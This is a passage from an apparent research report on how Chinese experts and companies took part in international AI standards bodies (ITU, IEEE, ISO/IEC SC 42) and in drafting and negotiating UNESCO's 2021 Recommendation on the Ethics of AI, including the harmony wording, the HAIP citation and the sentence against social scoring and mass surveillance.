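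Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) reported that campaigners objected to the proposals as a threat to civil liberties. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, complained that the meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present", as quoted in Hi-Network's *Chinese tech companies to shape UN standards on facial recognition* (2023). Their absence matters because technical choices in a surveillance standard also affect privacy, and an engineer checking whether two cameras can exchange data has no particular reason to raise that issue. If a specification lists identifying faces in a crowd among a camera network's functions, a city that copies it into a tender will buy that function, perhaps without having debated it.

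A second complaint was that African states tend to go along with what China and the ITU propose because they lack the resources to develop standards themselves. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online, made this point to the Financial Times.

The newspaper contrasted the ITU with the IETF, the IEEE and 3GPP, which it described as regional and dominated by European and North American industry. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* drew a similar contrast. The contrast is too simple for 3GPP, which sets the standards for mobile networks and has a Chinese standards association among its partner organisations. Chinese companies probably went to the ITU because governments carry more weight there and many of those governments represent the customers the companies wanted, not because every other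 forum had shut them out.

The leaked texts were proposals, so they are good evidence of what the three companies wanted but weak evidence of what the ITU's members would accept. Proposals are also easy to make, and Sheehan and Feldgoise report complaints that Chinese participants submit dozens of low-quality ones to ITU-T committees, often because the government pays a subsidy for each. Many commercial firms have stopped taking part in ITU-T or following its standards. Zhao Houlin headed the ITU at the time, but the study groups draft the standards, and nothing in the Financial Times report links him to these proposals.

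A standard can still have effects even if most of the industry ignores it. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are expected to base technical requirements on international standards where these exist. Sheehan and Feldgoise explain that if China gets a domestic standard through the ITU, it can impose that standard at home as an "international" one and put foreign companies at a disadvantage. A standard can also have effects when African states adopt it as policy, as Wingfield described. In both cases, the ITU must adopt the proposal first.

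### Federated learning at the IEEE

Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and chief AI officer of the Chinese online bank WeBank, chaired the IEEE working group on federated learning, which developed a Chinese-led standard in these years. Federated learning lets several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each bank, for example, trains a copy of the model on its own customers' records and sends only the resulting adjustments to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the adjustments and returns an improved model, and the cycle repeats.

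Engineers first used the term "federated learning" for training across large numbers of mobile phones, and researchers including Yang extended the idea to cooperation between institutions. According to IEEE (2021), the association approved the project in December 2018 and the finished text in September 2020, and published it in March 2021. The text defines federated learning, describes its types and the situations each suits, and covers performance and legal requirements. The IEEE classes it as a "guide", which sets out good practice and alternatives but imposes no requirements. It had some uptake outside the IEEE. An ITU document cites it as helpful for considering how federated systems work and what managing them requires.

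Ant Group, Alibaba's financial-technology affiliate, led a second IEEE standard, number 2830, on protecting data during machine learning by processing it in a secure area of a computer's hardware. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reports that Ant initiated the project, chaired the working group and spent two years on the draft with two universities, a research laboratory and CESI, which also coordinates China's work in SC 42.

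Both projects offer technical ways to protect privacy, which suited the businesses of the firms involved because they handle large amounts of financial data. The projects are separate from the IEEE's ethics initiative, whose main text, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), discusses the values that designers should respect. Leading a technical working group did not give Yang or Ant Group a part in writing that text, so their work is not evidence that Chinese experts shaped the IEEE's ethical guidance.

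Yang's post is also weak evidence on whether seats create standing, because he was already well known in the field. In 2017, before the IEEE project began, he had become president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, which runs one of the field's largest academic meetings.

### Did China steer the rules?

Chinese policy documents strongly suggest that the government wanted influence over AI standards. Its 2017 AI development plan uses the word "standards" 24 times, nearly as often as "policy", and sets a target of having initial AI standards by 2020. Ding and colleagues give several motives. Companies whose patents become part of a standard collect royalties from everyone who uses it. Officials also did not want China to be left out of setting the rules for AI, as it had been for the early internet.

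Some Western commentators inferred a coordinated campaign from such aims. The Diplomat's *Is China Stacking the Technology Deck by Setting International Standards* (2021) described a state-directed strategy to gain a structural advantage, partly by deliberately seeking influence in the international bodies. War on the Rocks' *The Measure of a Country* went further and called China Standards 2035, then still forthcoming, an "aggressive strategy" that would help secure the Communist Party's future. The project's outcome counts against that prediction. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe it as a research project whose recommendations favoured a stronger role for industry, provoked intense infighting in the Chinese bureaucracy and never took full effect.

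There is some evidence that Chinese participants broke the rule requiring experts to act in a personal capacity. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that, at two meetings on telecoms standards, Chinese participants were told they had to vote for Huawei's proposal. To find out how common this was, Sheehan and Feldgoise read responses to a US government inquiry from fifteen American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said that the concern existed. The two analysts acknowledge that some organisations may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington, but standards professionals told them much the same in private.

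Much of the alarm about Chinese influence rested on counts of participation, which are a poor measure of it. SESEC's *Participation in ISO* lists China as taking part in 732 ISO committees in November 2021, more than any other country. Sheehan and Feldgoise give 668 for the same year, which puts China third. By either count China was present almost everywhere, but it held only 69 ISO secretariats, the sixth most, and SESEC treats secretariats as a better sign of influence. In *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023), ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues that American security officials wrongly equated a growing number of Chinese submissions with growing influence.

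The record of SC 42 better fits the modest reading of China's influence. China led one of five working groups and edited between a fifth and a sixth of the documents, which is not disproportionate for a country with one of the world's two largest AI industries. The documents it edited were mostly about computing methods and data, while people from other countries led the work on trustworthiness, ethics and management systems. If China had been determined to write its values into AI standards, it would surely have started with the groups that dealt with values. Ding and colleagues forecast that China would contribute most on products and applications, but this was only partly right, since a Japanese convenor led the group on applications.

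The argument for Chinese influence is stronger at the ITU. Its members include many governments that may adopt a standard unchanged, and the rights experts who might have objected were mostly absent. But the argument concerns the sale of surveillance equipment more than general principles for AI.

### The committees since 2022, and the people in them

SC 42 has grown a great deal, but China's formal position in it has hardly changed. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating members and more than 800 experts, with 40 published documents and 61 in progress. Sun Ning, who still leads WG 5, is the only person from China in the 19 officer posts listed. Diab is still the chair.

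China's domestic effort looks larger. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended the mirror committee's second "standards week" of 2025, held in December, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). SESEC also reports that Chinese experts hold leading posts elsewhere under JTC 1, including the chair of the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces.

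Little connects these committees with the Chinese experts who later became prominent in frontier-risk diplomacy. Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Gong Ke, Zhang Linghan and Andrew Yao do not appear among the officers and editors in SC 42's plans for 2020 and 2022. The lists leave out ordinary working-group members, so some of the five may have had minor roles, but none owed their standing to a leading post there. The two kinds of work also came under different ministries. CESI answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whereas Xue and Zeng's National Governance Committee came under the Ministry of Science and Technology. A foreign host who asked one ministry's contacts for a speaker might not have heard of the other's experts.

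The seats were also less likely to make their holders known. When Liu Tangli gave up the WG 5 post, China kept it, and it went to a colleague who already worked for the group. An outsider looking for a Chinese voice on AI risk would have had to read the committee's internal plans to find either name.

Frontier risk now has at least a marginal place in SC 42's programme. Each of the committee's groups now draws up a long-range plan, and WG 5 lists a "potential AGI related topic" for the period more than five years ahead. No other group mentions AGI in the 2025 business plan's summary of those plans.

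## UNESCO's expert group and its two drafts, 2020

UNESCO's Ad Hoc Expert Group dealt with values, whereas Chinese experts in SC 42 worked mostly on computing methods and data. Zeng Yi, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles in 2019, was one of the group's 24 members. This gave him a chance to put his own ideas into a text meant for every country. Several phrases in the group's two 2020 drafts resemble his other work, though it is hard to prove that he supplied them.

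### How the group came about

COMEST, UNESCO's commission of independent experts on the ethics of science and technology, prepared for this work with a preliminary study of AI in 2019. UP' Magazine's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reports COMEST's main argument, that no global instrument yet covered all the areas that guide how people develop and apply AI. The study focused on UNESCO's own fields of education, science, culture and communication, but also covered peace, sustainability, gender equality and the challenges facing Africa.

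In November 2019 the General Conference discussed the study and asked the Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, to prepare a recommendation for its next session, in 2021. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), the secretariat's briefing paper for the new experts, credits the study to an "Extended Working Group" of the commission but doesn't name the authors, so it is unclear whether a Chinese scholar helped write the study.

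UP' Magazine reports that the 24 experts Azoulay appointed in March 2020 came from every region and from science, civil society, government and business. It names members from Cameroon, France, Morocco and Rwanda. At least two others, Zeng and Amandeep Singh Gill of India, came from Asia. India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel* notes that Gill had run the secretariat of the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Jack Ma had co-chaired.

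Because UNESCO balanced the group by region, Zeng was competing mainly with other candidates from Asia and the Pacific, and China was an obvious place to look for candidates. His selection is good evidence that UNESCO knew of him and found him suitable, but weaker evidence that he already stood out worldwide.

The members elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, as chair. She also belonged to COMEST, the commission whose study had started the process.

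### Six weeks of drafting and 50,000 comments

The experts had the final say over the content and structure of their draft, but the secretariat gave them substantial material to start from. In its paper, the secretariat proposed three "foundational values": human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. It also included a long table of possible principles, most of them from UN bodies, European institutions, the OECD and Western professional or academic groups. The secretariat thought the hard part would be clarifying what the principles meant and making them work in practice, because existing lists already agreed on many of the headings.

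The COVID-19 pandemic prevented the group from meeting in person, so it worked online from the end of March until early May. UNESCO (2020) announced on 27 April that the experts had begun drafting. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) is dated 15 May, less than three weeks later.

Consultation on this version ran from June to August. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the revised text of 7 September, lists on its cover more than 800 online responses, over 500 participants in regional meetings, and about 500 more in public workshops. Together they produced more than 50,000 comments. Other UN agencies held their own discussion in July, and the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020) called the May text "a solid foundation" for consultation.

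The group began its revision in August and held its second meeting, again online, from 31 August to 4 September (UNESCO, 2020). The 24 experts could not have assessed 50,000 comments one by one in that time. UNESCO's staff, who supported the group throughout, probably sorted and summarised the comments first, which would have given the staff some influence over which criticisms the experts considered.

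The experts expanded the text from 111 numbered paragraphs to 141 and replaced eleven policy actions with ten broader policy areas, including new ones on gender and health. They made "ethical impact assessment" the first policy area. This is a procedure for working out, before an authority adopts an AI system, whom it might harm and how to prevent that. The secretariat's influence is easy to trace here because it had recommended such an assessment in April. The clearest sign of Zeng's influence, which is harder to find, is in the preamble.

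### HAIP and its authors

The May preamble cites six initiatives by companies, professional bodies and non-governmental organisations:

- the IEEE's work on *Ethically Aligned Design*
- a World Economic Forum text on technology governance
- ten principles from UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation
- the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI
- the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (HAIP)
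- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organisations

The September preamble adds the Toronto Declaration, on equality in machine learning. HAIP is the only Chinese text on either list.

It is also the only one without a well-known organisation behind it. In their 2018 comparison of AI principles, Zeng and colleagues attribute HAIP to a "HAIP Initiative" and name no individual author. Their reference points to a web server at Zeng's Institute of Automation that also hosts his home page. HAIP very likely came from Zeng's institute, and probably from his research group, but this evidence doesn't establish that he wrote it.

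In that comparison, HAIP touched on eight of the ten topics that the researchers looked for, but it ranked only sixteenth of 27 texts when they counted more specific keywords, because it included little detail. A drafter who wanted a thorough set of principles would have had better choices. The most likely explanation for its place in the preamble is that someone in the process, probably Zeng, already knew it.

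The rest of the May list is also weak evidence for this. Five of its six initiatives appear among the 13 texts that Zeng and colleagues had listed under academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations. However, four of the five were widely known, and the secretariat quoted several of them in its own table. The secretariat also gave the experts a separate list of sources to consider, so someone on the staff could have suggested HAIP.

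The citation was a small gain, because a preamble of this kind acknowledges earlier work without committing anyone to its contents. Both drafts also mention the report of Ma's UN panel and the outcomes of the AI for Good summits, but they do not name the Beijing AI Principles or those of the National Governance Committee. HAIP would have been an odd choice if Beijing had been using the group to promote an official Chinese text.

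### Harmony in the drafts and in Zeng's work

Within weeks, the experts introduced harmony, which was not among the secretariat's three values or the twelve general principles that COMEST had identified. The May draft includes "Living in harmony" as one of six values, along with human dignity, human rights, leaving no one behind, trustworthiness and protection of the environment. Living in harmony means that AI should not set people against each other or threaten their coexistence with nature. In September the experts reduced the list to four values. They no longer listed trustworthiness separately but kept harmony under the title "Living in harmony and peace".

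Zeng had been arguing for harmony in a more unusual sense. In 2018 he and his colleagues objected that existing principles were too centred on humans, and wanted "harmonious" principles that would consider both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, the slides for his November 2020 talk in Europe, describes harmonious AI as "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis". One slide shows machines becoming more like humans, and humans more like machines, until both turn into superintelligent, conscious beings.

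If Zeng proposed harmony as a value, his colleagues accepted the word but not his idea of AI as a partner. In the May draft, harmony concerns relations among people and between people and the natural environment. The September draft extends it to "humans, non-humans, and the natural environment". "Non-humans" probably means animals rather than AI, since the same passage refers to "all living creatures" and the preamble mentions animal welfare. The September draft also rules out legal personality for AI systems and recommends that governments make people aware of the tendency to treat AI as human.

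A passage in both drafts is closer in wording to Zeng's slides. It says that every human being "belongs to a greater whole, which is diminished when others are diminished". Zeng's slides trace harmony to Confucian thought, the Japanese concept of *wa*, and Ubuntu, an African philosophy summed up as "I am because we are". The slide's definition of Ubuntu includes belonging "in a greater whole" and being diminished when others are, which is almost the same wording as in the drafts.

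Zeng gave that talk after the group had finished both drafts, though, so he may have learned the phrase from his colleagues. Several of them were African, and the chair, Ruttkamp-Bloem, taught in South Africa. In June 2020 she said that AI should enhance "human flourishing and peace and harmony", according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. Three months later, the group added "peace" alongside "harmony" in the title of the value. The idea clearly appealed to members other than Zeng, and its appeal in several cultures may explain why it got through the revision.

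The September text also describes an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity" that tends towards consensus. Such a bond could conflict with individual freedom. Zeng's slide on *wa*, for instance, describes members of a group who put its harmony before their personal interests. The draft partly addresses this concern by stating that international human rights law should guide decisions when values conflict.

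Harmony was also an official term in China. The first principle of the National Governance Committee, on which Zeng sat, is "Harmony and Human-friendly" in the English text from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019). Even a record of Zeng proposing harmony at UNESCO would not show whether he was arguing for his own philosophy or for a term his government already favored.

### What the drafts say about long-term risk

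Each draft includes a sentence about how AI might eventually affect the way people see themselves. The May version warns that in the long term "AI systems could challenge human's special sense of experience and consciousness", which would raise further concerns about autonomy, worth and dignity, "but this is not yet the case". In September the experts replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and deleted the closing reassurance. The deletion changes little, since "in the long term" already places the concern in the future. Neither version deals with physical danger or with people losing control of a machine.

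A second passage in the May draft comes much closer to frontier risk. Under the heading of safety and security, the experts call for continuous support for strategic research on the risks of "different approaches to realize long-term AI", "to avoid catastrophic harms". They do not define long-term AI, but in the 2018 comparison Zeng and colleagues treat artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as matters of long-term design, and recommend preparing for the risks in advance.

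The passage also resembles the long-term clause of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, though that clause does not mention catastrophe. The resemblance is the best evidence in either draft that Zeng contributed to the substance as well as the preamble. But other members could have raised the same concern, which was familiar by 2020 to anyone following the debate on AI risk.

The September draft still includes a call to "continuously support strategic research on potential safety and security risks", but it refers to the risks of "AI technologies" in general and drops the references to long-term AI and catastrophic harms. In other respects the safety provisions became firmer. The September draft assigns support for the research to member states, whereas the May draft had left open who should provide it. The experts also extended an earlier proposal for international standards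 with "measurable, testable levels" of transparency to cover safety.

The group removed the warning about catastrophe before governments received the draft for written comments. The experts may have been responding to the consultation, or they may have preferred to cover all AI in one sentence. Zeng may have agreed with them. But if he wanted a UN text to mention catastrophic risk from advanced AI, his fellow experts, not governments, decided against it.

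### What the members have disclosed

The published drafts do not attribute any words to individual members. The secretariat had asked the experts to write the text "collectively", and in June 2020 Ruttkamp-Bloem told Engineering News that she was not yet free to say which issues the group was considering. She said the most important task for her and the other officers was to find ways to reflect every member's expertise.

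The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs, claims little for him in *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics*. It says that he was one of the 24 drafters but does not attribute any passage to him, although an institute's own website would be a natural place to do so. It calls the Recommendation "a world effort" and credits the expert group, the secretariat and the negotiations between governments.

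Omissions are just as hard to attribute. For example, COMEST's study included democracy among its principles, but neither draft has a principle of that name. The September text does mention democracy elsewhere, such as in its passage on transparency. The drafts contain no explanation for the omission, and the Chinese member was one of 24 who could have been responsible.

### Zeng's second role at UNESCO

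From 2020, according to BrainCog, Zeng was also a consultation expert to China's National Commission for UNESCO. This meant he advised a national body with an interest in UNESCO's decisions while serving on the Ad Hoc Expert Group, where he was supposed to give his own opinion.

This need not have broken any rule. UNESCO had deliberately included people from government in the group, and the secretariat's paper allowed member states to send observers to the second meeting. The rule that members serve in a personal capacity cannot stop someone from using in one role what he learned in the other. Zeng could have told the commission which ideas were gaining support, or learned from its staff what Beijing would find hard to accept, without instructions from anyone. It is not known whether he did either.

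The order of the two appointments is unknown. If the commission appointed him first, it may have put his name forward to UNESCO, and he would owe that seat partly to his position at home. If UNESCO appointed him first, the commission may have recruited him because he was already in the expert group. The possibility that the UNESCO seat raised his rank in China in this way makes it harder to separate the two explanations.

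Zeng had some official backing before either appointment. In 2018 a research centre under the Ministry of Science and Technology supported his comparison of AI principles, and that year he also became an invited expert at what appears to be the same centre. The research grant and advisory post show that the ministry knew his work on AI ethics two years before UNESCO chose him, though they do not amount to high political rank.

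Zeng's position changed again when governments took over the text. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance reports that he contributed to the intergovernmental stage "as a representative of China". He had helped write the draft as an independent expert, and now worked on it for one of the states that would decide what to keep. This gave China a representative who knew which parts the expert group had found difficult to agree on.

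## The governments' negotiation and China's assent, 2021 to 2022

UNESCO sent the expert group's September 2020 draft to its member states and asked them to comment by the end of the year. From then on, governments controlled the wording. Zeng Yi, who had helped write the draft, now took part as a representative of China.

The governments made two changes relevant to his influence. They removed harmony from the list of values, and the citation of HAIP, the principles hosted on his institute's server, disappeared. They also added a sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance, which foreign critics often associated with China. China still joined the other member states in adopting the text in November 2021.

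### How the governments worked

Forty-eight member states and two observers sent comments, including proposals for new wording. UNESCO's secretariat spent January and February 2021 working these into the text, according to the *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). The revised draft went to a special committee of technical and legal experts, which met online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. Governments had nominated these experts, unlike the 24 who wrote the original draft. Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired the meetings. The other officers came from Namibia, Spain, Slovenia, Mexico and Bangladesh, so China had no role in running them.

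In April the committee got through only a small part of the text, although states had agreed to discuss only substantive amendments that were highly important to them. Al Mulla then arranged consultations between the two sessions, which drew 130 experts from 70 countries. Delegates met on 12 days over three weeks and spent more than 40 hours on paragraphs 26 to 134, discussing over 300 amendments. Each country could explain why it wanted a change.

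These consultations could not decide anything, so the June session still had to approve the paragraphs one by one. A state could reopen a point there, but Al Mulla held delegates to amendments they had already submitted. Many delegates withdrew proposals that nobody else supported. This procedure favoured states that had allies and met the deadlines. Individuals had much less influence over the text than in the expert group. Zeng could still explain what the experts had meant by a phrase, but he could not keep it in the text if enough governments disliked it.

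### What changed between September 2020 and June 2021

The table compares the draft UNESCO circulated in September 2020 with its *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June, the last day of the negotiation. "AI actors" are people or organisations involved at any stage of an AI system's life, from researchers to users.

| Passage | September 2020 | June 2021 |
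|---|---|---|
| Title of the value | "Living in harmony and peace" | "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" |
| What AI actors should help to bring about (paragraph 22) | "harmonious and peaceful life" | "peaceful and just societies", consistent with human rights |
| The "greater whole" to which every human belongs (23) | "is diminished when others are diminished in any way" | "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
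| What solidarity tends towards (23) | "consensus with others and harmony with the natural environment" | "care for others and the natural environment" |
| What AI should not undermine (24) | People's safety | People's safety, freedom and "autonomous decision-making" |
| What AI should not threaten (24) | "harmonious coexistence" of humans, non-humans and nature | "coexistence" of humans, other living beings and nature |
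| Decisions that humans must finally make (26) | Those involving life and death | Also those with effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance (26) | Not mentioned | AI systems "should not be used" for either |
| HAIP (preamble) | Cited | Not cited |

The governments' changes to the value all weaken the group's claims on the individual. They kept the "organic, immediate, uncalculated" bond of solidarity but replaced consensus with care, and they added freedom and independent decisions to the things AI must not undermine. They also deleted the closing argument that division would harm "humankind as a collective".

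The rapporteur gives no reason for removing harmony, but the wider debate suggests one. Some states worried that readers might treat ethics as a replacement for human rights law. The chair of the original expert group assured them that the experts did not intend this, but delegates insisted on a clear order, with human rights law as the most important source and ethical values as guidance. The rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD) had raised the same concern from outside. Its comment of 30 April, *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), warned that some people saw ethics as a way to avoid their obligations under human rights law, and that governments could interpret undefined terms as they liked.

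Vagueness cannot fully explain why the governments dropped "harmony". The term was undefined, but they replaced it with "just" societies, which they did not define either. GPD complained about that phrase in April and again in August. Harmony's place in official Chinese language may have counted against it, but the rapporteur does not record any delegate making that objection.

The harmony language seems to have been dropped early. In April the committee dealt with the paragraphs up to number 25 and left five unresolved, none of which belonged to this value. The later consultations started at paragraph 26, so governments had almost certainly settled the new wording by the end of April. It may date from the secretariat's revision in January and February. Commenting in April on a draft published before the first session, GPD objected to the aim of ensuring "just" societies, which matches the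 wording of the new paragraph 22. This is weak evidence, since the September draft also uses the word "just" in its passage on transparency.

### What happened to HAIP

Governments wanted to avoid long lists, which are hard to complete and soon out of date. On 24 June they approved the removal of three lists from the preamble, and the rapporteur reproduced them in an annex to the report. This is why the Recommendation does not cite well-known texts such as the Montreal Declaration. Someone must have deleted HAIP before the lists were moved, because the annex includes the six other initiatives that the September draft had listed beside it, but not HAIP.

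The rapporteur does not record who removed HAIP, the only Chinese set of principles on the lists, or why. The reason may have been innocent, since HAIP was the least known text on its list. Over the same period, the list of intergovernmental work gained two entries, the Global Partnership on AI and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. China belonged to neither. Iran asked for the lists to be removed altogether, arguing that states did not agree about their contents, but the rapporteur does not record China taking a position.

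HAIP's removal had no practical effect, but it is evidence of what different seats allow. A member of the drafting group, probably Zeng, got this obscure Chinese text into a UN draft. He was also present at the next stage, this time with a government's backing, but the text was still removed.

### Chinese philosophy or Ubuntu

According to the rapporteur's report, the African philosophy of Ubuntu inspired the passage about a "greater whole" in the September draft. The report records this as the answer to the United Kingdom's question about what paragraph 23 was based on. It cites three writers on African thought, among them Moeketsi Letseka, who translates the central idea as "a human being is a human being because of other human beings". It does not mention Confucius or any Chinese source, although a reader who knew Zeng's work could have concluded from the draft's harmony language that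 Chinese philosophy had shaped it.

This is also relevant to whether Zeng supplied the wording, which closely resembles the definition of Ubuntu on one of his slides. If the paragraph came from Ubuntu, the phrase more likely reached the draft through the group's African members or someone who had read the same literature. Zeng could have proposed it himself, but then a Chinese member would have been putting forward an African idea.

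The attribution covers only one paragraph and does not explain why the experts chose harmony for the title. Governments had removed that word by the time the rapporteur wrote the report, so nobody had reason to ask about it. A value can also have several sources, and Zeng, whose slides drew on both Ubuntu and Confucian thought, may have helped his colleagues see harmony as something their traditions shared. But the claim that Chinese philosophy shaped the Recommendation itself is weak, because governments removed the words that best supported it and the part they kept has a documented African source.

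### The sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance

Paragraph 26 concerns proportionality, the idea that a method should go no further than its purpose requires. In the June text it ends with "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour, usually so that an authority can reward or penalise them.

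None of the September draft's 141 paragraphs contains the words "social scoring" or "surveillance". The draft does address related dangers, for instance by asking states to give people a right to have their personal data erased, set up independent oversight, and give extra protection to biometric data and data on political opinions. A state could have derived limits on surveillance from these provisions, but the experts had not stated those limits explicitly.

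Governments probably added the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance to paragraph 26 between late April and late June 2021. In its April comment, GPD quoted the paragraph's passage on life-and-death decisions, which still had its September wording. By June, governments had rewritten that passage to include irreversible decisions, and the new sentence came directly after it. GPD's August comment on the final text, *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), welcomed the reference to social scoring and mass surveillance as "additional language". Paragraph 26 was also first on the agenda of the consultations between the sessions. This evidence is indirect, because GPD could have overlooked the sentence in April, but it all suggests the same period.

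The rapporteur names no sponsor for the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance. GPD noted that the sentence brought the Recommendation into line with efforts in the European Union, where the European Commission had proposed a law in April 2021 that would forbid some forms of social scoring. European governments therefore had an obvious model for the part on social scoring, but less of one for the part on mass surveillance. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, praised the language on mass surveillance in its statement *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* and said it was "sorely missing" from the Commission's draft.

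GPD accurately described the sentence as a call for prohibition, but the sentence does not impose one. It uses "should", and states apply the whole Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", a phrase that Russia proposed for the preamble. The paragraph also does not define social scoring or mass surveillance, so a government can accept the sentence and maintain that nothing it does amounts to either practice.

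### Whose objections the rapporteur recorded

UNESCO named seven governments in its account of the disagreements, but not China. The United Kingdom and Singapore wanted different wording on privacy. Singapore also worried that a general duty to share code could damage intellectual property and cybersecurity. Japan thought it was too early to permanently rule out legal personality for AI systems. Poland and Morocco raised a point about national constitutions.

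Russia and Iran appear far more often. Both wanted to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights" and to make open data subject to national law. They also had concerns about protecting whistle-blowers, a category their laws do not recognise. Russia objected to the term "gender diversity" and thought the section on monitoring overemphasised evaluation, which it did not regard as UNESCO's job. Iran wanted the text to condemn "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions that states impose without UN approval. The majority turned down most of these requests.

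The report does not establish that China agreed with everything. States often appear by name because they asked the rapporteur to record their position, and a government that preferred discretion could choose not to ask. Several objections are anonymous. For example, "a few" states wanted more references to peace, security and stability, and an unspecified small number supported Iran on sanctions. China may or may not have been among them. The report also does not list the 300 amendments by country or include what delegates said to each other in private.

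Another reason for China to stay quiet was that other governments were asking for things it also wanted. Iran and others secured a reference to the UN's 1986 declaration on the right to development, a right China has long promoted. In September the experts had written that states "should" respect sovereignty in the use of data. By June this had become "national sovereignty must be respected", although governments also dropped the term "data sovereignty". China has argued for national control over data and the internet for years, so it could welcome the firmer wording whoever had proposed it. The negotiation therefore did not go entirely against Chinese positions, even though Zeng's vocabulary disappeared.

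The lack of recorded objections is slightly more informative in the case of social scoring and surveillance. Russia and Iran had the rapporteur note even minor reservations, so a government that found the new sentence intolerable could have done the same, but none did. China probably found it tolerable, whether because it agreed, because the text was voluntary, or because it did not want to be the only state on record defending mass surveillance.

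### China's assent in November 2021

The text then went to the General Conference for governments' last chance to object. A Japanese government briefing, 総務省's *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022) ("UNESCO's Recommendation on AI Ethics"), reports that Russia, China and others raised further technical amendments and points for discussion on the draft resolution. Many countries welcomed the text, and the conference adopted it without substantive changes. The briefing does not specify what China asked for, so it is not evidence that China objected to the surveillance sentence. It does show that China still had points to raise in November, after the rapporteur's report had attributed none to China by name.

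The briefing also shows how governments use experts who are supposed to speak only for themselves. Japan's ambassador told the conference that Osamu Sudo, a retired University of Tokyo professor, had contributed through the expert group, and mentioned Japan's financial support in the same passage. Like Zeng, Sudo had been one of the 24 independent drafters, yet his government counted his work as part of Japan's contribution. Foreign officials used to this practice would hardly have been surprised when Zeng moved from the expert group to the Chinese side.

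The published text of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives 23 November as the date of adoption. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2022) gives 25 November and reports that all 193 member states adopted the text unanimously, naming the United Kingdom and China among them.

China's support was easy to call ironic, since foreign newspapers had for years described the country as the leading example of both social scoring and mass surveillance. UNESCO's officials avoided the subject. According to South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, Gabriela Ramos, who led the work on the Recommendation, said that such technologies were invasive and infringed human rights, but did not name any country. This presumably made it easier for China to agree.

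Specialists on Chinese law partly answer the charge by pointing out that the social credit system consists mostly of many separate agencies' records and blacklists of, for example, companies that break safety rules or people who defy court orders to pay debts. Some cities have tried points schemes for residents, but no national score ranks every citizen, and most of the record-keeping needs little or no AI. If that is right, China could accept a sentence against social scoring by AI without expecting to change its system.

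The answer does not work for mass surveillance. Chinese firms had proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and city-wide video monitoring two years earlier, and China's own cities use such technology extensively. The government would have to argue that its camera networks are ordinary policing, which it is free to do because the term is undefined. The charge of irony is stronger for the second half of the sentence than for the first. Even so, the text is voluntary and China can interpret it for itself, so it is poor evidence that China changed its mind or broke its word.

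### Implementation since 2022

Computer Weekly quoted the Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, as saying that UNESCO would ask states "to report regularly on their progress and practices". To help states, the June text provides for the ethical impact assessment that the experts had proposed and for a readiness assessment. The readiness assessment examines a country's laws, institutions, education, infrastructure and economy to find out how prepared it is to apply the Recommendation. In 2022 UNESCO formed another expert group to help put the Recommendation into practice.

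Governments had weakened both tools before they were created. In September 2020 the experts had proposed that UNESCO help "Member States" with them, but in 2021 governments changed this to "interested Member States", so a country has to want the help. The experts had also suggested publishing an index to compare countries' policies. This would have put some pressure on governments that did little, because UNESCO could have ranked them without their consent. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications does not include an index in its summary of what UNESCO is to do under the adopted text.

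These provisions make it hard to judge what China's assent has meant in practice. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether China has reported to UNESCO on its progress or carried out the readiness assessment. Doing neither would break no binding obligation, though under UNESCO's rules China is expected to report.

Other Chinese activity is weak evidence that China has implemented the Recommendation. Zeng's research centre in Beijing describes its work as support for implementing it, but a research centre cannot report for a government. China also issued its own ethical guidelines, but the South China Morning Post noted that they came out more than a month before UNESCO's text. China therefore did not write them to carry out an adopted Recommendation, although its negotiators had known the final wording since June. Evidence of implementation would have to be more specific, such as a rule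 that cites the Recommendation or an official assessment of a Chinese surveillance system against paragraph 26.

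## Other channels abroad, 2018 to 2022: health, arms control and AI-risk researchers

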